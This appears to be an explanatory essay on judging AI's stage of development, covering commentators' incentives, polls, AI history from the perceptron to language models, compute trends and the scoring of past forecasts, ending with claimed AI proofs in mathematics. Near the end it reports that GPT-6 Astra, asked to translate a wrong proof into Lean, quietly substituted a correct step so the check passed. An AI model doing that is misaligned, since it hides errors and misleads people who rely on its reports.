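Many people who comment on AI's stage of development stand to gain from how others judge it. A company raising money for data centres benefits if investors believe that most of the growth is still to come. Newport lists claims that company leaders made in 2025, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying that AI was beginning to surpass people at almost all intellectual tasks, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta saying that superintelligence was "now in sight". At the time, Meta was reportedly offering up to $300 million to recruit AI researchers. The same companies also sell today's models, so they have a reason to present AI both as ready for work and as having barely begun.

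Critics and other commentators have interests too. Marcus had predicted a disappointment for years, and he called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". A commentator known for a prediction gains standing when it seems to come true and loses some by admitting that it didn't. Journalists need stories, and a boom or a collapse makes a better one than a steady rise. Wiblin's employer, 80,000 Hours, advises people on careers that reduce the risks of AI, and its advice seems more urgent if AGI is near.

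A claim is weaker evidence when the speaker benefits from it, though it may still be true. Suppose a developer would announce rapid progress 95% of the time if progress were rapid and 80% of the time if it had slowed, and would otherwise admit a slowdown. A listener who thought rapid progress was 50% likely should raise that to only 54% after the announcement. If the developer instead admits a slowdown, the listener should consider a slowdown 80% likely, because the developer would rarely admit one unless it were true. By the same reasoning, a report of an impressive result is stronger evidence when it comes from a critic.

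The percentages are invented, and real speakers don't always follow their financial interest. A developer might play down its progress to avoid regulation, or exaggerate the danger of its models to make them seem powerful. Some speakers also change their minds in public to their own disadvantage. Wiblin described his January episode as perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published.

People's interests most easily shape claims that nobody can check. Auditors and investors can check Anthropic's revenue, which Wiblin puts at a rate of $47 billion a year in May 2026, and that revenue is good evidence that customers find the models useful. But nobody can check whether AI is in its infancy until it has matured or failed to, so a speaker who says it is in its infancy takes little risk of being proved wrong.

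### What the polls ask

Polls have asked Americans how fast AI is advancing, which is a different question from how far along it is. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% found it too slow and 16% were not sure. In May, YouGov (2026) found 71%, 27% and 2% for the same three answers. Excluding the people who were not sure, Pew's figures become 75%, 23% and 2%, so the higher share in May does not show that opinion had shifted.

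To say that AI is improving "too quickly" is to judge what society can cope with, so someone can say it whether they believe AI will stop improving next year or keep improving for a century.

Two other polls come closer, one looking back and the other forward. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026), 58% of 1,741 voters said that AI had made their lives noticeably different from a few years before, and 34% said it had not yet changed them much. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. These respondents may not expect much better AI, since companies could cut jobs by making more use of existing models. Pollsters could measure how far along people think AI is by copying the design of Quoidbach and colleagues, asking half the sample how much AI's abilities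 have changed in the past five years and the other half how much they will change in the next five.

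## Connecting seventy years of AI with present systems

The field of AI is much older than the recent changes that most adults can judge from memory. John McCarthy and three colleagues named it in their proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. The proposal already listed "neuron nets" and "self-improvement" among its topics, and today's language models descend from research of that decade. Of the few people who see the connection, some see seventy years of broken promises and others see a long trend that forecasters could have followed all along.

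### From the perceptron to language models

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published a design for a machine that learned to classify things from examples. His perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. After each example, every weight changes by this rule:

new weight = old weight + (correct answer − output) × input

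The constant follows the same rule, with 1 as its input. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, both equal to 1, and the correct output is 1. The weights and the constant start at 0, so the total is 0 and the perceptron wrongly outputs 0. Each weight and the constant then rise by 1, so the same inputs now give a total of 3 and the correct output. Artificial neurons had existed for 15 years by 1958, but people had chosen their connections by hand. Developers still train networks by adjusting weights after errors.

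A single perceptron can't learn some very simple rules, such as outputting 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A perceptron with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. To follow this rule, it needs w₁ + b and w₂ + b to be above zero, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be too. It must also output 0 when both inputs are 0, so b can't be positive. Then w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large as that sum, and the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed such limits in a 1969 book, and interest in neural networks fell.

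A layer of neurons between input and output removes this limit. But Rosenblatt's rule needs a correct answer for every neuron, and nobody knows what the ones in the middle should output. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train these middle neurons. The method works backwards from the output to calculate how much a small change in each weight would change the error. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by a weight w of 0.5 and then by a weight v of 2, so that an input of 1 gives an output of 1. A small change in w changes the output by twice as much, and a small change in v by half as much. If the output should have been higher, training raises both weights, w four times as much as v. The calculus was centuries old, and others had derived the method earlier. People in 1986 were impressed that the middle layers learned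 useful features that nobody had designed.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network in a contest for labelling photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Almost every part of the network was old. Yann LeCun's group had used the same general type on handwritten digits in 1989, and backpropagation set the weights. The main difference was scale. The network had 60 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs for five or six days, using two graphics cards made for video games.

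Networks for language had their own bottleneck, because they read a text one word at a time and each step had to wait for the one before. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, instead computes for each word a weight for every other word and takes a weighted average, so that "it" might draw mostly on the noun it refers to. The idea of such weights, called attention, came from a 2014 translation network. The transformer was new in relying on attention alone, which let developers process all the words of a training text at once and spread the work over many chips.

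Large language models are transformers that learn to predict the next token. In 2003, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a network to predict the next word. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion weights, almost 3,000 times as many as the 2012 image network. After seeing a few examples in its input, it could do tasks that nobody had specifically trained it for. The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models also has a precedent in Arthur Samuel's checkers program from the 1950s, which adjusted how it scored positions.

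The line from early neural networks to present systems is obvious only in hindsight. For most of the seventy years, neural networks were a minor branch of AI, and a forecaster in 1970 would have had little reason to follow them rather than any of a dozen other approaches.

### Why few people see the connection

One reason is that the meaning of "AI" changed. For decades it mainly meant programs built from rules that people wrote by hand. In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, to survey the field. His *Lighthill Report* (1973) grouped neural networks with the study of the brain and treated robots and general problem-solving programs as the core of AI. According to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, the companies that sold AI in the 1980s mostly sold expert systems, which applied specialists'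 knowledge to narrow areas such as medical diagnosis or mineral prospecting. As late as 2020, Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* argued that "machine learning" was a better name for most of what people called AI.

The same product could also change its method without its users noticing. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes such a change in programs for reading printed text. At the end of the 1980s, engineers designed detectors for the parts of each letter. A decade later, the best programs learned everything from examples. Moravec linked the change to faster computers.

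People also stop calling a problem AI once a computer has solved it. Daring Fireball (2016) quotes the AI historian Pamela McCorduck, who observed that each success brought critics who said "That's not thinking". When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, most people concluded only that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculations, according to American Heritage. Kasparov had sensed an "alien intelligence" during the match. He had credited the machine with a mind partly because he couldn't see how it worked; one of Deep Blue's engineers later revealed that the strange sacrifice that had puzzled him was a glitch, Distillations reports.

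Many researchers had expected a program to need something like general intelligence to beat a chess champion, but Deep Blue did so even though it could only play chess. It was reasonable for critics to drop chess from the list of tests for intelligence. However, replacing solved problems with harder ones distorts judgements of progress. Suppose a list from 1960 has 20 problems, computers have solved 15, and people have replaced each of those with a harder one. The list still has 20 unsolved problems, so the field appears to have achieved nothing, although it has solved three quarters of the original problems.

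No benchmark covers all seventy years of AI, so nobody can correct this impression by looking at a chart. Error rates in labelling images fell from 28% in 2010 to under 3% in 2016, below the human rate of about 5% (McCorduck, 2019, *This Could Be Important*), and the test was then of little further use. METR's time horizon data start with GPT-2 in 2019. Extending their 207-day doubling time backwards would give the best AI of 1998 a horizon of about 15 trillionths of a second. Yet by 1998 the US Post Office was using programs to read handwriting on mail, which takes a person a second or so. Either the horizon grew much more slowly before 2019 or the measure makes no sense for narrow programs.

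Chess comes closest to providing a long series of AI measurements. In Moravec's chart, the ratings of the best programs climb steadily from about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, or 46 points a year. Ratings have no maximum, so the measure never saturated. However, it covers only one skill, and language models were not developed from the programs on the chart.

Most people also first encountered products called AI only recently. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million users two months later. By McCorduck's count, about two thirds of American adults already carried AI in their smartphones by 2018. Many of the Americans who did not report using AI in YouGov's 2026 poll presumably use it on their phones without counting it as AI. People were also talking to computers decades before ChatGPT. At Stanford in 1965, McCorduck watched a visiting Soviet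 computer scientist, Andrei Yershov, try a program called Doctor. He knew that it answered typed sentences by following simple rules, but within minutes he was telling it his worries about his wife and children.

### Seventy years of training compute

Training compute is the best candidate for a data series that connects the eras. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many arithmetic operations it took to train each of 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022.

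| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | all | 21 months | about 7 billion-fold |
| 2010–2022 | all but the very largest | 6 months | about 50 million-fold |
| Late 2015–2022 | the very largest | 10 months | about 200-fold |

Before 2010, training compute grew at roughly the pace of Moore's law. Had that pace continued, compute would have grown only about 100-fold from 2010 to 2022. Sevilla and colleagues found that growth became faster without a sudden jump in the amount of compute. The OECD's more recent figure of over fourfold growth a year since 2010 fits the six-month doubling time, so the data show no lasting slowdown so far.

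Earlier attempts to measure this trend while it was under way went badly. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, estimated in 2018 that compute was doubling every 3.4 months, based on 15 systems. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov pointed out that GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the most demanding system of 2017. At the 2018 rate it should have needed roughly 500 times as much, so growth seemed to have stalled. Sevilla and colleagues attribute both results to a group of unusually large models that companies began to build in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo. A few of these models made growth look too fast in the 2018 estimate, and Lyzhov's comparison made it look too slow because it started from one of them. Sevilla and colleagues say they picked out this group by intuition and are not confident in the distinction.

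The early part of the series rests on only 19 systems, and Moravec's account conflicts with it. He writes that the computers available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, or a million instructions per second, from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. If training compute doubled every 21 months, it would have grown about 120,000-fold in those years. Longer training runs could account for some of the difference, and milestone systems may have had better machines than most. But a straight line fitted to 19 points could easily miss a decade or more without growth.

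Compute matters to the forecast if more of it reliably produces better AI. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that it does, because general methods that can use ever more computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. Researchers tend to build in what they know, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a method based on search or learning overtakes theirs once computers are fast enough. In chess and Go, programs that searched many positions beat those that imitated human understanding. In a government-sponsored speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that encoded knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

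Lighthill had drawn the opposite lesson in 1973. He found that programs succeeded only when programmers supplied a great deal of detailed knowledge, and that extra computing power hardly helped. He attributed this to the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program has to consider multiplies with each extra step. A program that considers 30 moves at each turn, for example, has 900 sequences to check after two turns and 729 million after six. Both men could be right about what they saw. Sutton agrees that human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program when computing power is fixed, and it was nearly fixed for the researchers Lighthill visited.

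Sutton's argument is about which methods win as compute grows. It doesn't establish how far they can go, and the economist J. Bradford DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks for which range of problems the lesson holds. Language models also fit the lesson awkwardly, because they learn mostly from what people have written, whereas Sutton wanted systems that discover things for themselves. The biggest difficulty for forecasting is that the falling cost of compute, Sutton's reason for expecting more of it, explains only part of its recent growth. Since 2010 developers have also bought far more chips every year, and spending can't grow at that pace for much longer.

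### The case that promises fail

People who distrust forecasts of rapid progress often cite Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who built some of the first AI programs. On 14 November 1957, Simon gave a speech that they had prepared together, later published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). It contained four predictions for the next ten years.

| By 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
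| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | EQP, a theorem-proving program, settled a conjecture in 1996 that had resisted mathematicians for 60 years, but a person had proposed it |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed test exists |
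| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | Did not happen |

Simon and Newell had some evidence. Their program had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of a standard work on logic. One computer designed small electric motors and another played fair checkers, but Simon warned his audience that there were still very few such successes. Moravec later called it a "giant mistake" to think that imitating the conscious surface of human thought would be enough.

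The ten-year chess forecast would have required hardware to improve much faster than it did. Moravec estimates that chess machines had to examine about ten million times as many sequences of moves to get from beginner to champion, or 23 doublings. Doing this in ten years would have meant a doubling every five months. It actually took 40 years, or about 21 months per doubling, the same pace as training compute.

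Simon's fifth prediction, which had no date, was that in a "visible future" the problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". It is the only one of the five about an endpoint, and nothing has refuted it so far. In 2020 Conversable Economist described AI as still a considerable distance from that endpoint. The distance is smaller now that agents can do some software tasks that take people a week, but the range Simon meant also included running organisations and drafting their policies.

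Lighthill wrote 15 years after the speech, when disappointment with AI was widespread. After a two-month survey, he concluded that no part of the field had achieved "the major impact that was then promised". A general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever", and reading handwriting appeared "completely out of reach". Enormous sums had been spent on machine translation with little result, and chess masters easily beat the best programs.

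Lighthill's dated predictions are mostly better than Simon and Newell's. He reported that people who had studied the field generally thought general systems able to learn from a large body of knowledge would not arrive in the 20th century, and they did not. He expected AI to split over the next 25 years into specialised engineering and the study of the brain, and to a large extent it did. He was wrong about particular tasks. By 1992 a program from Carnegie Mellon could transcribe any English speaker, with a vocabulary of several thousand words. Post offices were sorting handwritten mail within the 25 years, and Deep Blue's victory came in the final year.

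He also argued that the intelligence in chess programs came from people, who wrote the formula for scoring positions, while the computer added only speed and reliability. That was still largely true of Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second and used scoring that grandmasters had helped to tune. It was no longer true of AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program, which started with only the rules.

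Lighthill's prediction that funding would fall is harder to score, because he helped to bring about the cuts. The British academic establishment, including the council that had commissioned him, lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, objected that the work Lighthill condemned was basic research into how intelligent behaviour arises. The next big British programme was a response to a meeting in 1982. Expert systems then attracted companies and investors, and a second, longer AI winter followed when most of the systems disappointed.

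The AI winters are strong evidence against trusting confident predictions of when AI will be able to do something. They are weaker evidence that AI can't do it, since programs later did most of the things on Lighthill's list of failures, years after funding and confidence had collapsed.

### Moravec's forecast from computing power

People who think the long trend was informative often cite Moravec's 1998 paper. He started from the retina, which detects edges and movement, as robot vision programs also can. Matching the retina takes about 1,000 MIPS by his estimate. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion operations a second. He then extended the trend in falling computing costs to the point where a machine that powerful would cost about $1,000.

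In 1998, Hans Moravec predicted that the hardware needed to match human intellectual performance would "be available in cheap machines in the 2020s", and in home computers before 2030. People often remember this as a forecast of human-level AI in the 2020s, but it was about hardware. He compared abilities to a landscape that water is slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the peaks to be underwater "within another half century", or by about 2048.

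The hardware forecast has held up well. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling the RTX 5090, a graphics card for games that does about 105 trillion operations a second, for $1,999, or just over $1,000 in 1998 money. The rest of the computer costs extra, and a graphics card is less flexible than the general-purpose machines Moravec had in mind, but his forecast allowed until 2030.

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power also gives a rough idea of training needs. The largest systems of early 2022 took about 8 × 10²³ operations to train, which would take a machine with that power about 250 years. Moravec also foresaw this problem, and expected companies to train programs on central machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those that would run them. Such a machine would finish in about three months.

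Moravec's forecast of the order in which abilities would arrive has been less accurate. AI systems are still weak at household tasks, as he expected, but they became fluent in conversation first, and he had placed social interaction among the last abilities AI would master. It is still unclear whether AI will master the rest by 2048. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also reasoned from computing power in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), and his forecast of superhuman AI in the first third of this century is also still open.

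This success has to be weighed against Moravec's earlier forecasts. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, lists them himself.

| When he made it | Estimate for the brain, operations per second | When and on what machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | about ten years, with a programme on the scale of Apollo |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | about 20 years, on a supercomputer |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | about 2020 or 2030, on a $10,000 computer |
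| 1998 | 100 trillion | about 2030, on a $1,000 computer |

In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Hans Moravec still thought human equivalence possible "perhaps by the next decade". The forecast of the late 1970s came true for hardware, since the fastest supercomputers of 1998 did a few trillion operations a second. By then he had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold, and nobody was going to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person. Extrapolating the cost of computing worked each time, but the estimates of how much computing power intelligence needs, and of who would pay for it, kept changing.

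The economist Robin Hanson raised a related problem in comments on the paper published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). He asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest computer any researcher had. If it depended on the typical researcher's computer, he pointed out, funders should give supercomputers to a few researchers and dismiss the rest. Something similar happened after 2015, when a few companies began to train models far larger than anyone else could afford.

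Neither reading of the record would have served a forecaster well at every date. In 1978, someone who believed Lighthill would have correctly expected no general AI by 2000, while someone who believed Moravec would have been disappointed within ten years. From 1998 onwards, Moravec was the better guide. A forecaster today doesn't know which situation applies, and people who quote only Simon and Newell, or only Moravec's 1998 forecast, have assumed an answer by choosing that example.

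### What the record implies about the endpoint

Over the past seventy years, AI as a field has kept advancing even as whole methods levelled off. Hand-written rules stopped producing much improvement in translation, speech and vision, and learned systems eventually replaced them. The replacements were usually based on old ideas. When neural networks won the ImageNet contest in 2012, Rosenblatt's learning machine was 54 years old and backpropagation had been well known for 26 years. In the 1970s, McCarthy thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. For neural networks, however, the main ideas came long before the computers and data they needed.

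If language models reach a limit, their successor may therefore already exist as a small, unfashionable line of research, but the record gives us no way to recognise it in advance. We also can't infer from the record that there will be a successor, because it covers only winters that ended and limits that developers overcame. The same doubt applies to the Lindy estimate, which makes an early end look much less likely if we count from 1956 instead of 2012.

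The compute series gives a rough idea of how long a gap between methods might last. Suppose the next method works only with 1,000 times as much training compute as anyone uses now. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, developers would reach that amount in five years. At the pace that held from 1952 to 2010, it would take almost 18. The actual time depends largely on how long companies can keep increasing their spending, so an end to the investment boom could turn a short pause into one as long as past AI winters.

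## Scoring past forecasts

Simon, Lighthill and Moravec's forecasts are hard to score because they rarely included a probability and sometimes had no date. Since 2021, researchers have collected many AI forecasts with both, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. The pioneers expected too much too soon, but recent forecasters have mostly underestimated progress, at least on benchmarks.

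### What a score needs

For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating doesn't help, because if the true chance is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so a fair comparison takes many questions.

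When forecasts give a number with a range, researchers can count how often the outcome falls inside it. An 80% range should contain the outcome about four times in five.

Both methods need an outcome, and the endpoint of AI progress won't have one until capabilities stop rising. Even then, people would need years to tell an endpoint from a pause like the AI winters. In the meantime, a forecast of the endpoint can be proven wrong only if it is too low. For example, the curve that Ge and colleagues fitted implied a ceiling of about four hours for the time horizon, and models passed it within months. The forecasts known to have failed will therefore all be underestimates, whether the true endpoint is near or far.

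If researchers expect a milestone in 2054, its arrival in 2026 would prove them wrong, but nothing can prove them right for decades. Suppose a survey correctly gives each of 40 milestones a 5% chance of arriving within two years. About two will arrive in that time, and commentators will probably write about those two rather than the rest.

Short-range accuracy is therefore the only evidence about who forecasts AI well, and forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters, the people with the best records on questions about world events, could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. Newer tests also mostly measure short-range accuracy. *ForecastBench*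 (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI systems predict future events, but few of its questions have an answer so far, and most of those cover the shortest time spans, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Good Judgment sells forecasts by humans, so it has an interest in pointing this out, but the point is correct. Nobody has shown that people who forecast well over months also do so over decades.

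### Benchmarks since 2021

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt published forecasts that he had paid professional forecasters to make about MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for high-school students. The best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. They had not expected a score that high until about 2025.

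The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a larger test. Between June and October 2022, the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in particular fields, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the two groups had done about equally well overall.

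Both groups underestimated AI progress, however, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were further off. Experts had given a 21.4% chance of models reaching the score they did on the MATH benchmark, and superforecasters had given 9.3%. Models also did better than expected on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. The participants overestimated climate technology over the same period, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

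The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a realistic possibility, joined the panel that August. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by several groups, including Todd's own, with 18 months of results.

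| Measure | Who forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems) | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
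| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most on both benchmarks. His FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was already too low a year earlier, when the best score was 40%. Epoch AI's correction of the benchmark in June 2026 probably explains part of the later rise, but the forecast would have been too low without it. Even if models could have earned nothing on the faulty 42% of problems, a score of 94% on the corrected benchmark would be equivalent to about 55% on the original.

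Todd's forecast of a 6-hour horizon by the end of 2026 looks about right, and his $225 billion forecast for the leading companies' revenue may prove too high. Three of the five outcomes fell within his ranges, and he underestimated the pace of progress in the other two. If he meant these as 80% ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about a quarter of the time. Five results are too few to measure a bias, but the larger groups erred in the same direction.

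He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, which make gains from a low score look smaller than they are.

Forecasts in one survey were much more accurate. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast results for that year. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, most of the median forecasts were close. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the outcome was 40.7%. The largest listed miss was on Cybench, a test of computer hacking, where the median was 20 points too low. This shows that forecasters don't always underestimate AI, but it doesn't contradict the other results, because people who choose to take such a survey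 probably follow AI closely, and they only had to look one year ahead.

### Forecasters who expected too much

Company leaders erred in the other direction. Todd estimates that their predictions would have held up well if people had read "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". The results in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) are worse. By September, its editors had settled five well-known predictions and counted four as misses, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But five cases are very few, and the editors set out to record the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the boldest.

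The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025 with many dated, numerical predictions, also forecast faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two members of the project that wrote it, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each prediction a pace, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. Progress on the numerical predictions ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

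In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen after 28 to 44 months, between August 2027 and December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing and staff to slow, which would push the dates later, not counting any speed-up from AI research. The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts earlier because of METR's findings at Anthropic.

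AI 2027's forecasters graded their own work, and the result depends on how they average. Combining the predictions by category gives a lower figure than averaging them individually, which gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They explain why they prefer the lower figure, though it is less flattering to them. Todd reads their later estimates as 70% to 90% and ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. Although the scenario was aggressive and overshot by a third, it came closer than many cautious forecasts, at least over this period.

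### How the wording of a survey changes the date

Surveys of AI researchers look much further ahead. AI Impacts put almost the same questions to researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who took part in October 2023. Together they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, if science continues undisrupted. That date had been 2060 in the 2022 survey, and it moved to 2042 in a further survey in December 2024.

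These dates depend heavily on the wording of the question. When the same 2023 survey asked about all occupations becoming fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later. But occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job. The gap between the two questions is more than five times as large as the widely noticed 13-year shift between surveys.

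Survey questions also differ in whether they fix the probability or the year. Some participants were asked for the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of happening, and others for the chance that it would happen within, say, 20 years. Someone with consistent beliefs would give answers that fit the same probability curve either way, but people given fixed years have tended to put milestones later. This may be because being asked for a date encourages people to imagine the event happening, while it is easy to give a low chance for the next 20 years.

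AI Impacts then has to turn each person's answers into a curve and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps take judgement. For example, if three researchers put the 50% date at 2030, 2045 and 2110, the middle answer is 2045 and the average is 2062.

The wording barely changed between successive surveys, so comparing their dates is more reliable than trusting any one of them. The forecast date was 38 years away in the 2022 survey, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. People who expect to move their date earlier next year should do so now, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that researchers were reacting too slowly. However, two moves would be in the same direction half the time by chance.

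Other groups expect AGI later. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert forecast that AGI would arrive in 2050 if it arrives this century, and the median superforecaster said 2047 under the same condition, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters had underestimated benchmark results more than the experts had, yet their date is slightly earlier, so people's errors on benchmarks don't reliably indicate whether their long-range forecasts will be earlier or later than others'.

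### The Navier–Stokes claim

One long-range forecast already seems to have failed. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of them, about 28 years before the median date.

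The Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem is whether a smoothly moving fluid can break down under the equations that describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's system concluded that it can. In its proof, a smooth force pushes a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex shrinks and spins faster until the fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the problem has four official versions, and OpenAI claims to have proved the two that amount to a disproof. As many as 10,000 agents worked on it for about 88 hours. OpenAI had set them to work on all six open Millennium problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said the company "didn't expect it to solve any".

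OpenAI published a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step. The Lean version passed this check, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the two are different proofs. In one step, the written proof controls a function using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version proves a weaker result that needs five. A later estimate of the effect of pressure has a different formula and argument in each.

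Bastounis and his colleagues also show how such a mismatch can hide a mistake. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which relied on the false factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². Astra was supposed to translate the argument into Lean, but it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the code passed. A successful check therefore supports the theorem but doesn't show whether the written argument is sound. They don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong.

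Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. So a computer has checked the theorem, but mathematicians have not finished checking the written proof. The institute had awarded no prize by 3 December, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), and OpenAI does not intend to claim one. Todd expects formal acceptance to take several years.

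Researchers can also dispute how much of the credit belongs to AI. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, using AI tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents didn't see the pair's work before it was public, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

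The forecast of 2054 would look too late even without this result. On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers posed in 1859 and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on the proof's 17 million lines of Lean code and found every step valid.

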